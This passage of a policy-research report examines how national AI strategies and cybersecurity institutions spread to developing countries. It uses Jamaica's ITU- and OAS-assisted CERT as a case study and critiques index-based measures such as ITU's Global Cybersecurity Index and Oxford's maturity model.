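National AI strategies have spread faster. Canada published what most researchers regard as the first in 2017, and China and Finland followed the same year. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) covers 205 countries, some of them outside the United Nations. It counts 95 published strategies, 30 in progress and 5 that governments had called for by the end of 2025. It includes only documents that deal solely with AI and cover the whole country, which excludes digital strategies with a chapter on AI.

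AI strategies took nine years to reach a total that cybersecurity strategies took almost two decades to reach, but their adoption did not take off as adoption of cybersecurity strategies did after 2010. By Faveri and Bhasin's figures, 49 countries had an AI strategy at the end of 2020 and 68 at the end of 2022. The number of new strategies per year has fallen since 2020, but so has the number of countries without one, and about 7 per cent of the remaining countries adopted one each year both before and after 2020. The 7 per cent is only approximate because the earlier totals may rest on slightly different definitions.

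Faveri and Bhasin do not break the total down by income group, but their appendix names the adopters, though it lists 93 rather than 95. Matching those names to the OECD's list of developing states and territories gives about 45, roughly half of the adopters but only about a third of the OECD's list. Of the roughly 25 states that the World Bank classes as low-income, only Ethiopia, Rwanda and Sierra Leone have a strategy. Burundi, Chad, Liberia and Mali are among the many with none in preparation.

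Adoption has been shifting toward emerging economies, which published more than half of the new AI strategies in 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. The Tashkent Times, reporting on an index by the consultancy Oxford Insights, names Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Uzbekistan and Zambia as lower-middle-income states that formalised their plans that year.

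All these counts are approximate because the trackers disagree about individual states. OECD's *AI governance in Africa* dates Tunisia's strategy to 2022, but Faveri and Bhasin list it as still in progress. Faveri and Bhasin count Mexico and South Africa as adopters, but Stanford HAI lists both as still drafting. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who compiled Oxford Insights' latest index, count Cuba as having a strategy, but Faveri and Bhasin do not. Nearly all the disputed cases are developing states, probably because their governments are more likely to have a draft, a framework or a document that is hard to find online. A total of 45 could easily be wrong by four or five.

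A published strategy also does not mean that a government is spending money on AI. Stanford HAI warns that its data show "policy intent rather than actual progress", and Iida and colleagues found that many states still lacked dedicated funding for AI.

AI agencies, which are harder to create than documents, are most common in high-income states. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) found a dedicated agency in 39 per cent of high-income states, 24 per cent of upper-middle-income states, 29 per cent of lower-middle-income states and 10 per cent of low-income states (2 of 20). The lower-middle group's lead over the upper-middle group is probably noise, since it comes from about 11 of 38 states against 12 of 49. The World Bank also warns of "AI-washing", meaning creating such bodies without the resources to change anything in practice.

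### What is known about why AI strategies spread

No one seems to have fitted a hazard model to AI strategies comparable to the one for cybersecurity. The 95 adoptions would be enough, since Kostyuk and Sidorova had about as many. Stanford HAI mentions cooperation, technical assistance and diffusion as part of the explanation but does not test them, and Faveri and Bhasin describe the causes as underexplored.

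Their own study is about content, which the cybersecurity model did not cover. They read 74 strategies available to them in English, including updated editions, and recorded which goals, approaches and principles each contained. Support for national research appears in 71 of the 74 and ethical use of AI in 68. Human rights appear as a goal in only 23, and fewer than 30 strategies concentrate on legislation and regulation. Governments have thus converged on the parts that commit them to least. Some of this convergence may come from the method, because a label as broad as "ethical AI use" would fit almost any government document. The evidence that strategies are becoming more alike over time is weaker still. The study plots how often each theme appeared per year rather than its share of that year's strategies, so 2019, when 18 of the 74 came out, looks like a peak for nearly everything.

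National and regional texts match most closely in Africa, where only two national goals were missing from the African Union's continental strategy. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little AI expertise of their own used the continental text as a blueprint. That is plausible for Kenya, whose strategy dates from 2025, but it cannot explain the first strategies of Mauritius, Egypt and Rwanda, which the OECD dates to 2018, 2020 and 2022. The African Union adopted its strategy in 2024 and may well have borrowed from those three.

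## Records and evaluations of assistance programmes

In the data behind the hazard model, states that never met an adviser from the Organization of American States (OAS) count the same as states that hosted several. Project records are better evidence of what the advisers did. Jamaica's records are fairly complete, and ten years have passed since its first strategy, which is long enough to see the results of the help.

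### Jamaica's strategy

In June 2013 the Jamaican government appointed a cybersecurity task force of officials, businesspeople and academics. In February 2014 the OAS began helping the ministry for technology with a strategy (South Florida Caribbean News, *OAS Co-Hosted Launch of Jamaican National Cyber Security Strategy*). In March, OAS staff met people from more than twenty public and private bodies, explained why such strategies matter, showed them examples from around the world and helped them choose the "pillars" of Jamaica's strategy (South Florida Caribbean News, *OAS and Jamaican Government Present Draft National Cyber Security Strategy*). The task force approved a draft in September, and the government approved the strategy in January 2015 and launched it on 28 January. Canada, the UK and the US funded the work. *OAS hails Jamaica's cyber security efforts* (Henry, 2015) reports that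 a senior OAS official congratulated Jamaica at the launch on its choice of model.

This is the organisation's usual method. *NCS* (2022), a handbook by the OAS and the non-governmental organisation Global Partners Digital, explains that its sessions begin with the purpose of strategies and the components of existing ones. Participants see other states' answers early, so their own text is likely to be similar even if everyone is sincere. The handbook also lists what prompts governments to start a strategy, including a cyberattack or a loan for digital investment. A lender that made a strategy a condition of the loan would be using coercion, but a government may also want to protect what the loan pays for.

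The Government of Jamaica's *National Cyber Security Strategy* was partly adapted to Jamaican conditions. It includes police figures on local cybercrime and describes an outsourcing industry with more than 14,000 employees, but its four pillars (technical measures, skills, law and public education) would suit almost any country.

The same OAS project also covered Dominica and Trinidad and Tobago from April 2014 to March 2015. According to Cybil Portal's *OAS/CCI/CTO*, an entry in a public database of cyber assistance projects, Dominica got as far as a draft strategy and a plan for incident response. In Trinidad and Tobago, the advisers helped plan a cybersecurity agency and advised on hiring a manager for the CERT. A year of similar advice led to quite different results, probably because the three governments were at different stages when it began.

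Under Jamaica's 2015 national cybersecurity strategy, the ministry and task force were supposed to write an implementation plan within three months. The government also intended to revise the strategy every three years "or as necessary", which would have meant revisions in 2018, 2021 and 2024. *Jamaica Marks a Decade of Progress in Cybersecurity as National Strategy Advances* (2025), the Office of the Prime Minister's account of an October 2025 government briefing at which the head of the CERT reviewed the decade, still dates everything from the 2015 text and mentions no later edition.

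### How ITU builds a CERT

Jamaica promised a CERT in its strategy and turned to ITU for help. ITU (2021) divides its standard CERT programme into assessment, design, establishment and enhancement.

A government first asks for help, and ITU sends it a questionnaire. ITU then holds a workshop to which ministries, courts, police, banks, telephone companies and universities each send one or two people. Within three months it delivers a report on how ready the state is, what a CERT would need and how to finance it. If the government wants to continue, it signs an agreement and transfers the money. ITU's experts then design the team, mostly remotely, with five working days in the country. Their design document covers the CERT's mandate, services, procedures, computer network, rooms and staff. The recommended equipment is only two firewalls, two sizeable servers, a backup system and good laptops.

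Installation starts only when the government has hired staff, found premises and bought the hardware. Local technicians set up the machines, and the experts remotely install the software, which includes a system for tracking incidents, a help desk, a website and a mailing list. The experts then train the staff to use it, answer questions for six months and hand over. ITU names the programme's two main risks as late recruitment, which holds up training, and delays caused by local events.

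Most monitoring tools come in the later enhancement phase, when a state can add forensic equipment, surveillance of government networks or decoy machines that record attacks. The hypothetical CERT with four staff and no monitoring tools is therefore close to what the basic programme is designed to produce.

Staff can practise at ITU's drills. A regional drill lasts five days, with two for training, one for a plenary meeting and two for national teams to work through simulated attacks, according to ITU's guide for organisers (2021). In 2024 ITU ran ten drills for more than 1,500 people from 146 countries (ITU, *Cybersecurity*). These figures measure attendance, but a team's results in successive drills would be much better evidence of capacity.

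### Cost, duration and completion

ITU's *Administrative Agreement*, a model contract from about 2013, has "XXX" in place of the country's name, except in one line that still reads "Ghana". The government pays 138,163 Swiss francs in cash, and ITU contributes staff time worth about 25,000. Travel and related expenses come to 34,960 francs, and the largest other item is 25,024 francs for adapting and developing procedures. A year of telephone and email support costs 13,800 francs. Training and its materials cost 12,512 francs, about 9 per cent of the cash.

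The government also provides the offices, the hardware and at least three staff, and it agrees to keep the CERT running afterwards. Three salaries over ten years would almost certainly cost more than everything in the contract. ITU's 2021 description of the programme says that governments mostly fund the projects themselves and that donors help occasionally. One exception is Kyrgyzstan, where ITU and the World Bank are paying, according to ITU's *Regional Initiatives for CIS*. Government funding complicates the theory of isomorphic mimicry, in which a government adopts a reform in exchange for a donor's money. Here the government often pays for the reform itself, although the price is low enough that paying it is weak evidence of commitment.

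The contract sets three indicators of success: a CERT operating by the end of the project, at least three trained officials, and a draft plan for building a national culture of cybersecurity. A team could meet all three without handling a serious attack. By 2021 ITU had also cut the support period from twelve months to six.

CERT projects take years. Malawi's ran from October 2019 to July 2023, according to Cybil Portal's *Establishment of a CERT (MWCERT) in Malawi*. A project in the Bahamas that combined an assessment, a strategy and a CERT ran from October 2020 to April 2024 (Cybil Portal's *The Bahamas National Cybersecurity Project*), and setting up the team took one year of that. Burundi's CERT was still in progress in 2021, and its project number suggests that work started in 2012.

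Most states that ITU assesses do not go on to set up a CERT through its programme. ITU's *National CIRT* lists 84 states and territories that have had an assessment and gives 17 as the number of countries where ITU has established or enhanced a CERT. The 17 includes Kenya and Barbados twice, once for founding a team and once for improving it, and the list of founded teams names 14 countries, not the 15 it announces. That is one in six of the 84 assessed. Some of the other 70 have set up a CERT by another route, so fewer than 70 ended up without one, but for most governments the programme's lasting product was a report.

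Jamaica is among the 14, but sources differ on when its CERT began. ITU's *Jamaica’s efforts to strengthen cybersecurity gains new impetus* (2015) gives 2013 as the founding year. The government wrote in its January 2015 strategy that work on a CERT had "commenced", and the Cybil Portal entry gives January 2016 as the launch. A data set of adoption dates could defensibly use any of the three.

### Jamaica's CERT after ten years

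Jamaica's terms were better than those in the model contract. In February 2015 ITU promised to supply hardware and software, and the OAS had offered money for equipment and training, according to UWI Mona's *Jamaica to Set up Cyber Incident Response Team*. At the ministry's request, the OAS sent specialists from Uruguay's national CERT to advise on handling incidents, according to South Florida Caribbean News' *OAS Deploys Team of Experts to Support Cyber Security Efforts in Jamaica*. Uruguay was on the OECD's list of aid recipients at the time, so the advice did not all come from rich states.

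The new team put much of its early effort into public awareness. Its objectives included making citizens aware of online dangers, along with minimum standards for organisations (JamaicaCIRT, 2016). Its director, Godphey Sterling, has said that the COVID-19 pandemic pushed the team to look for breaches and weaknesses instead of waiting for reports (Jamaica Observer, *JaCIRT evolves into national cyber authority for enhanced cybersecurity*). In 2022 the team opened a national security operations centre, which gives it current data on threats.

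That is real technical capacity, and it arrived about six years after the launch. The sequence fits the theory that form can come before function better than the theory of mimicry, which predicts no change. Most of the evidence comes from the director, who has reason to show progress but also to stress shortages when asking for money. Sterling told the Jamaica Observer (2025) that capacity had grown in a "very slow but steady way".

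Jamaica's CERT rests on a Cabinet decision. It has no statute and no power to enforce standards, and Sterling expected a law to take two to four years. The longest undetected intrusion it had found in Jamaica lasted nine months. Sterling has called low or absent reporting the CERT's biggest challenge, according to the Office of the Prime Minister. These are problems of authority and trust, which ITU's contract does not supply.

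Outside money is still important to Jamaica's cybersecurity. In May 2023 the government announced a US$10 million project, including US$6.5 million in loans, funded by the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) and the US aid agency USAID, according to Our Today's *Government allocates US$10 million to strengthen national cybersecurity framework* (2023). The project began in September 2025, after the US government had closed USAID, and should end in March 2031. Our Today's *Government, IDB to invest $150m in cybersecurity project for 2026/27* (2026) names only Jamaica and the IDB as funders. According to the IDB, the project will pay for 15 scholarships, better university courses for about 225 students and specialised training for 25 professionals. Jamaica is borrowing for this training ten years after it adopted a strategy with skills as one of its four pillars.

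Other Caribbean states have made less progress. In a project document on the region, the IDB reported that most of the countries it covered had no strategy and that their government response teams had at most five professionals.

### What before-and-after reviews can show

Jamaica's record is a history, which is weaker evidence than an evaluation, and many project records are weaker still. The Malawi entry is marked "Finished", but under "Outcome" it still gives the original aim, that ITU "will assist" the regulator, and no result.

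Unlike a count of workshops, repeat reviews can show whether a state's capacity improved and in which areas. Reviewers use a maturity model from Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre to grade a state's policy, culture, skills, laws and technology. They assessed Kosovo in 2015 and again in 2019, a period that covers most of its 2016–2019 cybersecurity strategy.

A rise in a state's grades between reviews does not show what caused it. For example, a state's average grade might rise from 1.5 to 2.0 over four years in which donors are active. If similar states without donors rose from 1.5 to 1.9 over the same period, the aid can account for only 0.1 of the 0.5. An evaluator who did not compare the two groups would credit the donors with the whole increase. Between 2015 and 2019, internet use was spreading everywhere, and companies were buying better security for their own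 reasons. The officials whom reviewers interview may also have learned between visits which answers reviewers consider good.

Many states lack even the earlier review. A study of southern Africa that used the same model was the first maturity assessment for most of the region, according to Cybil Portal, so there was no baseline for judging earlier aid.

An evaluator could use ITU's list to find states that were assessed at about the same time, and compare those that went on to installation with those that stopped. The groups would still differ, because ITU installs a CERT only where the government has found staff, rooms and money, and such governments might have improved anyway. Comparing states that finished early with those still in the queue would be fairer, since both wanted a CERT enough to pay for it. Lesotho would be worth including because it appears on ITU's list of completed assessments,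 which seems to predate 2024, and ITU assessed its readiness again that year.

Overlapping donors also complicate evaluation. Jamaica has had help from the OAS, ITU, Uruguay, Canada, the UK, the US and the IDB, so even a large improvement would be hard to credit to any one of them. *Between ambition and pragmatism*, from the EU's security research institute (EUISS), examines how such fragmentation, in both ideas and operations, affects results. According to Cybil Portal, the EU's own programme, Cyber4Dev, ran for 66 months with nine priority countries and relied on a Northern Irish aid body and government agencies from Estonia, the UK and the Netherlands.

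### Dependence and surveillance

Aid that builds capacity can still be objectionable. A state may come to depend on its advisers, and a donor may want that. Buchan and Devanny, in a paper on South Africa's cyber strategy, discuss the country's ties to Russia and China and suggest that "like-minded" states such as the US concentrate on cyber assistance there. They also want the assistance to serve South Africa's development, but influence is plainly part of their case.

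The risk of dependence seems small for software. ITU's model contract gives the government the source code at no extra charge, so the system can keep running after the contractor leaves. Money and expertise are harder to replace, as Jamaica's new loan illustrates.

Building the capacity that donors want also increases the risk of surveillance, because the tools that let a CERT find an intruder in a government network also let it see what officials and citizens send through that network. No statute authorises or limits the work of Jamaica's operations centre. There is no sign that the centre has misused its data, and the strategy promises to respect constitutional rights. But the planned law, as Sterling describes it, is about sanctions for companies that ignore security standards, so limits on the CERT itself would need separate provisions.

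Practitioners accept part of this criticism. The OAS handbook warns against using any guide or assessment tool "out of the box", and Global Partners Digital helps civil society groups raise human rights while governments are still drafting. EUISS has published a case for treating security as a means to development instead of an end in itself. Enrico Calandro, co-director of C3SA, the research centre behind the southern African study, said strategies alone would not be enough and countries would have to work hard on implementation. These are sensible answers to the charge of copying, but they do less to answer the charge of dependence, because implementation is the expensive part and the poorest states would need outside money for it.

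### Assistance with AI

The AI programmes resemble the early stages of the cyber ones. UNESCO, which Finnemore found had taught states to want science policy bodies, now offers governments an AI readiness assessment. It covers law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology, and ends in a country report with recommendations. This is similar to the first phase of ITU's cyber programme. ITU can follow its report with design and installation, but no comparable package exists for an AI safety institute.

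Canada and the UK finance research networks through a five-year partnership called Artificial Intelligence for Development. One of these, the Asia AI4D Observatory, began in February 2026 and will run for three years under LIRNEasia, a policy research organisation, and three partners. *LIRNEasia leads new Asia Observatory on Responsible AI Innovations for Development* (Perera, 2026) describes plans to compare countries' progress, collect examples of responsible AI, produce policy tools, and provide training and advice to governments. The observatory will also map each country's computing power, data and skills, which is useful to ministers but does not provide the computers needed to test models.

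The UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building in July 2024. That September, member states asked the Secretary-General to propose ways to finance such work, and the resulting proposals include a global fund that would rely on voluntary contributions.

On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China had proposed a year earlier and which will have its headquarters in the city. The signatories include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian states, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The article gives the organisation's aims as cooperation and global governance but does not mention a budget or programme.

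| Programme | Texts | Training | Computing power | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAS help with Jamaica's strategy | Sample strategies and drafting advice | Workshops | None | Three donor governments paid for the advice |
| ITU's CERT programme | Design document and procedures | Yes, plus drills | State usually buys its own servers | State usually pays |
| UNESCO readiness assessment | Country report with recommendations | Not the main purpose | None | Pays for the assessment, not for carrying out its advice |
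| Asia AI4D Observatory | Comparisons, policy tools, examples | Yes, with advice to governments | Maps it but does not supply it | Canada and the UK fund the organisations that run it |
| UN capacity-building plans | Resolutions and proposals | Planned | Planned | Voluntary fund proposed |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | Founding agreement | None announced at the signing | None announced at the signing | None announced at the signing |

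All these programmes supply texts more readily than anything else. A state that wants to test AI models needs computing power, access to the models, and specialists, but the AI programmes already under way offer at most some training for this work.

### Whether rival sponsors change what states copy

Countries have followed rival models before, in cybersecurity. Belarus, Ukraine and Uzbekistan copied Russia's concern with harmful information, while Jamaica chose the pillars of its cybersecurity policy with an organisation funded by Canada, the UK and the US. All four countries produced official security documents, but Jamaica differed from the other three on what to protect. Belarus has now signed the Shanghai agreement alongside Russia.

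If AI follows the same pattern, sponsors will affect what a strategy contains more than whether a state has one. The Canadian and British programme defines responsible AI as safe, rights-based, sustainable and inclusive, and a government that works with it will probably repeat those words. But a rival sponsor may find few commitments to human rights to remove, because most of the strategies that Faveri and Bhasin read left human rights out of their goals even before the Shanghai organisation existed.

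Rivalry between sponsors could matter more for capacity. A government with two possible sponsors can ask for more than a workshop, such as computing power and models, which companies in both China and the US could supply. These would give the state capacity that a readiness report does not, but it would then rely on a sponsor's technology to judge the risks of AI, and that sponsor's companies may have built the models the state needs to test. The cyber programmes seldom created this problem, because a CERT's basic software is cheap and its staff can inspect the code.

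## National indices and maturity scores

Piecing together the history of Jamaica's CERT takes a dozen sources. Donors and ministers are unlikely to do this for every state, so they compare states by score. ITU's index puts Jamaica in the third of five tiers, with Nigeria and New Zealand.

### How ITU builds its index

ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024) is the fifth edition of an index that began in 2015. It has five pillars, each worth 20 points. The legal pillar covers laws on matters such as cybercrime and data protection. The technical pillar covers CERTs and security standards, and the organisational pillar covers strategies and the agencies responsible for them. The capacity development pillar covers awareness campaigns, training and education, and the cooperation pillar covers agreements with other states or with companies.

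Each government names an official, known as a focal point, who answers 83 questions with "yes", "partial" or "no" and attaches evidence. A single link, document or photograph is enough. ITU's staff check that the evidence fits the question and send the corrected answers back for the focal point's approval. A "yes" earns 1, a "partial" earns 0.5 and a "no" earns 0. The score for a pillar is then

pillar score = 20 × (w1q1 + w2q2 + ... + wnqn)

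where q is the mark for a question, w is its weight, and the weights within a pillar add up to 1. ITU averaged the weights from proposals by 140 experts, and about 90 per cent of the group worked for governments, according to ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024).

A national CERT with four staff and no monitoring tools would earn full marks on the Global Cybersecurity Index (GCI) question about whether a national CERT exists. A CERT that a government was still setting up could earn half. ITU, which publishes the index, gives "A country that scores high in the GCI is more cybersecure" as an example of an incorrect statement. It says the correct reading is that the country has more of the listed measures in place.

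Of the 194 countries in the index, 172 named a focal point and 152 returned a questionnaire. For the other 42, ITU staff searched for public evidence, sent the results to each government, and used them unchanged if the government did not reply. Some of these countries may have low scores because their governments did not send the documents.

The latest edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index is from 2024 and uses data from 2023 and 2024. ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026) schedules data collection for August to December 2026 and the report, tentatively, for late 2027.

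### The 2024 results

ITU counted 132 countries with a national cybersecurity strategy, up from 107 in 2020, and 139 with an active CERT. Nine African states published their first strategy in that period. The summary of ITU's report lists 83 countries as engaged with a regional CERT association, but a later page lists 115 as members of regional CERT organisations. ITU does not explain the difference.

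The average score was 65.7 out of 100, 27 per cent higher than in 2020. Countries did best on the legal pillar and worst on the technical and capacity-development pillars. This is what one would expect if countries can pass laws more easily than they can build capacity, but it is weak evidence, because a pillar's average also depends on how demanding its questions are.

| Tier | Score | Countries |
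|---|---|---|
| 1, Role-modelling | 95 to 100 | 46 |
| 2, Advancing | 85 to under 95 | 29 |
| 3, Establishing | 55 to under 85 | 49 |
| 4, Evolving | 20 to under 55 | 56 |
| 5, Building | Under 20 | 14 |

About 18 of the 46 countries in the top tier are on the OECD's list of developing states, including Bangladesh, Pakistan, Rwanda and Tanzania. New Zealand is two tiers below them. It may have fewer of the listed measures, or its government may have sent less evidence, and the tier does not show which.

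The scores' rapid rise is another reason to doubt that they track capacity. Pritchett and colleagues estimated that the weakest states, at their historical pace, would need centuries to reach Singapore's level of government effectiveness. On ITU's index, the average country gained 14 points in about four years. ITU changed some questions and weights during that time, and cybersecurity is a small part of government that could improve faster than the rest. Still, publishing documents that quickly is much easier than training analysts that quickly.

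### Practice behind the totals

Some of ITU's own figures cover what governments do with their institutions. The table lists three common formal measures beside steps closer to practice.

| Formal measure | Countries | Step closer to practice | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| National cybersecurity strategy | 132 | Strategy with an action plan, plus national audits | 64 |
| Legal measures to protect children online | 164 | Strategy to protect them, with current initiatives | 94 |
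| Agency responsible for cybersecurity | 161 | Such an agency, plus cooperation between agencies | 118 |

Sixty-four countries, fewer than half of those with a strategy, had both a plan for carrying it out and audits, which check whether organisations follow security rules. Another 19 had a plan but no audits. The audits in those 64 countries may not all be effective, since ITU lists how to run national audits effectively as a question for further research.

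The figures for agencies are more encouraging. In 2020, 92 of the 136 countries with a responsible agency (68 per cent) also reported cooperation between agencies. By 2024 the share had risen to 73 per cent, although the number of agencies had grown by 25. The share would probably have fallen if governments were founding agencies only for show. However, governments mostly report this cooperation themselves.

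Richer countries are much more likely to have a CERT. ITU found one in 89 per cent of high-income countries, 70 per cent of upper-middle-income countries, 67 per cent of lower-middle-income countries and 46 per cent of low-income countries.

Drills are a better sign that a team works, but only if the team runs them itself. In 2023, 140 countries took part in ITU's regional drills and 139 had an active CERT, so at least one took part without one. ITU noted that many national CERTs attended regional drills without organising any at home. A drill abroad trains two or three analysts, while one at home also tests whether banks and ministries know whom to call.

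ITU's staff also found that many governments had joined, or were joining, international cybersecurity agreements that their own focal points did not know about. A country can still earn points for such an agreement.

Some of the report's measurements do not depend on governments' answers. One is of the use of DNSSEC, a technique that lets a computer check that the address it has received for a website is genuine. In November 2023, the security company Dreamlab Technologies found it among 0.43 per cent of providers in Africa, 1.52 per cent in Asia and the Pacific, 11.28 per cent in Europe and 13.13 per cent in the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics. Asia and the Pacific has 11 countries in the top tier, while the CIS, which had the highest rate of DNSSEC use, has none. A region can therefore have countries in the top tier while a basic protection remains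 rare there. This does not prove that the tiers are wrong, because DNSSEC is only one technique among many and the companies that run domain names decide whether to use it.

### Nigeria's law and its institutions

Nigeria scored 19.52 out of 20 on the legal pillar, its best result, according to the Nigerian business news site Nairametrics. But its total put it in the third tier, which covers scores from 55 to just under 85, so it averaged between about 8.9 and 16.4 out of 20 on the other four pillars.

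*Nigeria's Cybersecurity Struggles* (Afon, 2024) describes problems that may explain those marks. The government launched a cybersecurity strategy in 2015 and updated it in 2021, but had not fully implemented it in government or business. The centre meant to coordinate national cybersecurity started late, the council meant to advise on cybercrime was largely inactive, and both were underfunded. Afon is a former president of Nigeria's association of cybersecurity experts, gives no figures, and recommends that the government work with the association on training. Still, the complaints are specific enough that the government could refute them if they were false. Iheanyi Nwankwo, a lawyer specialising in information technology, has also called for a new central cybersecurity authority and more training.

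They disagree with ITU's marks even on the law. Afon calls the Cybercrime Act of 2015 outdated and says it has no provisions on ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Parliament amended the Act in 2024, which may have addressed part of this criticism. But ITU does not measure how governments apply their laws, so a law can be nearly complete by its standard and still be of little use to a prosecutor.

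Revising a strategy after six years while the council behind it is idle looks like isomorphic mimicry, though Afon describes only one point in time. Afon also attributes the top scores of Mauritius and Rwanda to their governments carrying out their strategies well. The index cannot support that explanation, because a strategy would get the same marks if nobody had carried it out.

### Oxford's maturity model

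The Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model, which reviewers used in Kosovo, is designed to capture more of the difference between having an institution and using it. Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre divides each of the model's five dimensions into factors, and each factor into aspects. Reviewers place every aspect at one of five stages:

- **Start-up:** the state has nothing in place, or only early discussions.
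- **Formative:** some activity has begun, but it is improvised and poorly organised.
- **Established:** the elements are in place and work, though nobody has thought hard about how to divide resources among them.
- **Strategic:** the government has decided which elements matter most in its circumstances.
- **Dynamic:** it can change course quickly when threats or technology change.

A panel that knew the four-person CERT would probably rate it as formative, whereas it would count as a "yes" on ITU's questionnaire. The panel's rating gives more information but depends on judgement. Reviewers hold workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil society groups, and the stage depends on how far the participants agree, even though some participants run the institutions under review.

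*From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) reports that Oxford and its partners have used the model more than 120 times in over 85 countries. That is an average of about 1.4 reviews per country, so more than half of the countries have probably had only one, and a single review cannot show whether a country is improving.

Both authors have worked on such reviews, and they argue that even an accurate one can miss the people the institutions are supposed to protect. They reread their studies of smart homes in Jordan, which is in ITU's top tier and has a data protection law. Visitors and household members often did not know that devices were recording them and had no accessible way to object. The person who bought a camera controlled it, even when it recorded domestic workers and children. Other researchers found similar problems in China and Kenya. One Kenyan study,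 based on 500 survey participants and 20 interviews, found that the country's data protection rules were not working in practice. Some households also cannot afford devices that they could manage safely.

Albayaydh and Flechais call this distance between institutions and households the "last-mile governance gap" and propose adding a few cheap household indicators to existing reviews. Their evidence shows that a country can have a good national score while its households are poorly protected. They do not compare Jordanian households with similar ones in a low-scoring state, which might be worse off, so the score may still be informative. Their examples mostly concern privacy, which is a task for data protection authorities more than for CERTs, but the point about who attends the workshops applies to CERTs as well. A panel of ministries and telephone companies may rate incident response highly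 without hearing from a small business that asked for help and got none.

### What predicts a high score

Calderaro and Craig (2020), in *Transnational Governance of Cybersecurity*, asked why some states score better than others on cybersecurity. They used ITU's indices for 2014 and 2017 and the National Cyber Security Index from the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian think tank. For each index they ran a linear regression, which estimates how much the score changes with one characteristic when the others stay the same. The 11 characteristics included international rivalries, known cyberattacks, democracy, civil war, membership of international organisations, income per head, and the number of scientific and technical articles published per million people. Because of missing data, the models of ITU's scores covered 142 countries and the model of the National Cyber Security Index covered 114.

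Only scientific and technical knowledge, measured by articles, predicted the score in all three. The model uses the logarithm of the number of articles, so each tenfold increase goes with roughly the same rise in score. Assuming natural logarithms, that rise is about 0.11 on ITU's 2014 index and 0.12 on the 2017 one, which both run from 0 to 1. Developed countries published an average of 1,127 articles per million people, and the countries that the UN classes as least developed published 11. That difference corresponds to 0.21 to 0.24 points. Developed countries averaged between 0.4 and 0.6 on the index and the least developed between 0.1 and 0.2, so the model links much of the gap to knowledge.

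Known cyberattacks and membership of international organisations were significant only for the 2014 scores. Democracies, which published strategies sooner in Kostyuk and Sidorova's data, did not score higher. Income per head had no clear effect once the model included articles. Calderaro and Craig's explanation is that wealth produces science, which in turn produces capacity. That may be right, but one year's data cannot establish the order of events, and rich countries publish so much more than poor ones that it is hard to separate the effects of wealth and knowledge in a regression.

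They recommend that donors concentrate on education and technical skills. The case for this depends largely on what the articles indicate. If they indicate how many engineers can defend networks, the correlation should be strongest on the technical pillar, but it was strongest on the legal pillar, at 0.62 compared with 0.56 on the technical one. The difference is small, but it allows another explanation, which is that states with good universities have more officials who can draft laws and fill in questionnaires.

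Using three sets of scores makes the finding more robust to the quirks of any one index, but not to a fault they share. The three correlate at between 0.66 and 0.85, and states score points on all three for having laws, strategies and agencies. Calderaro and Craig have therefore found a good predictor of how many institutions a state has, and they say that they do not study outcomes such as infection rates. Whether science also predicts a capable CERT is still an open question, though it seems likely, since a CERT needs a supply of analysts to recruit.

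### What happens when governments aim for the score

The foreword to ITU's 2024 index calls it encouraging that states are writing the index's measures into their national plans. This gives officials a clear list of things to do, but it also changes what the score means, because, according to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

A minister might have money for only one improvement this year. A new regulation on reporting data breaches would raise the country's score. Hiring two more analysts for the national CERT probably would not, because the country already has full marks for having a CERT. This gives the minister a reason to choose the regulation, even though the analysts might be far more useful to a hospital under attack.

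ITU's other roles strengthen the incentive. It tells governments that they can raise their scores by enacting measures that match the indicators and ensuring their data are complete. It also designs the index, scores the answers, and offers governments help with strategies, CERTs and drills that count towards their scores. According to ITU's guidelines for the sixth edition, its member states have recommended that it use the gaps in the index to guide its cybersecurity work. The index shows a gap for a state with no CERT, which may then get help, but it may show none for a state with a weak CERT.

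ITU kept the weights secret while governments were answering the 2024 questionnaire, so they could not concentrate on the questions worth the most points. At its members' request, it also replaced rankings with tiers, which gives governments less reason to seek an extra half a point just to overtake a neighbour. ITU acknowledges that tiers have a weakness too, because more and more countries will reach the top one. Only 30 would have done so in the previous edition under the same thresholds.

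An index can also push governments to make their institutions work. Afon used Nigeria's tier to demand money for the coordination centre, much as employees and activists used formal commitments in the studies by Edelman and by Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui. Questions about drills and audits also help, because a government has to organise some to earn the points. The more such questions ITU includes, the less harm it does when governments aim for the score.

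It is hard to tell from the published totals how strongly governments respond to ITU's index. ITU changes its questions between editions, so a researcher could check whether states adopt a measure faster after ITU starts asking about it. A jump in adoption with no matching change in practice, such as in the use of DNSSEC, would be good evidence that the index spreads formal measures without building capacity.

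### Frameworks and implementation in AI

The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, publishes the Global Index on Responsible AI, which distinguishes more sharply than ITU does between having AI governance and having it work. The first edition, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (2024), concluded that AI governance "does not translate into responsible AI". The second came out on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. It covers 135 countries and the period from November 2023 to September 2025.

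The Global Center on AI Governance hired a local expert in each country, so governments did not assess themselves. The experts recorded whether a country had a framework (a law, policy, strategy or guideline) on each topic, and looked separately for evidence that it was being carried out. They found such evidence in 55 per cent of cases worldwide and 45 per cent in the Global South, according to the centre's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The average score was about 35 out of 100, with 55 in the Global North and 27 in the Global South.

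These percentages could be too high or too low. The centre counts consultations, as well as budgets and monitoring systems, as evidence of implementation, and a government can hold a consultation without changing anything. An expert may also miss implementation in a poor country because its government publishes little about its work.

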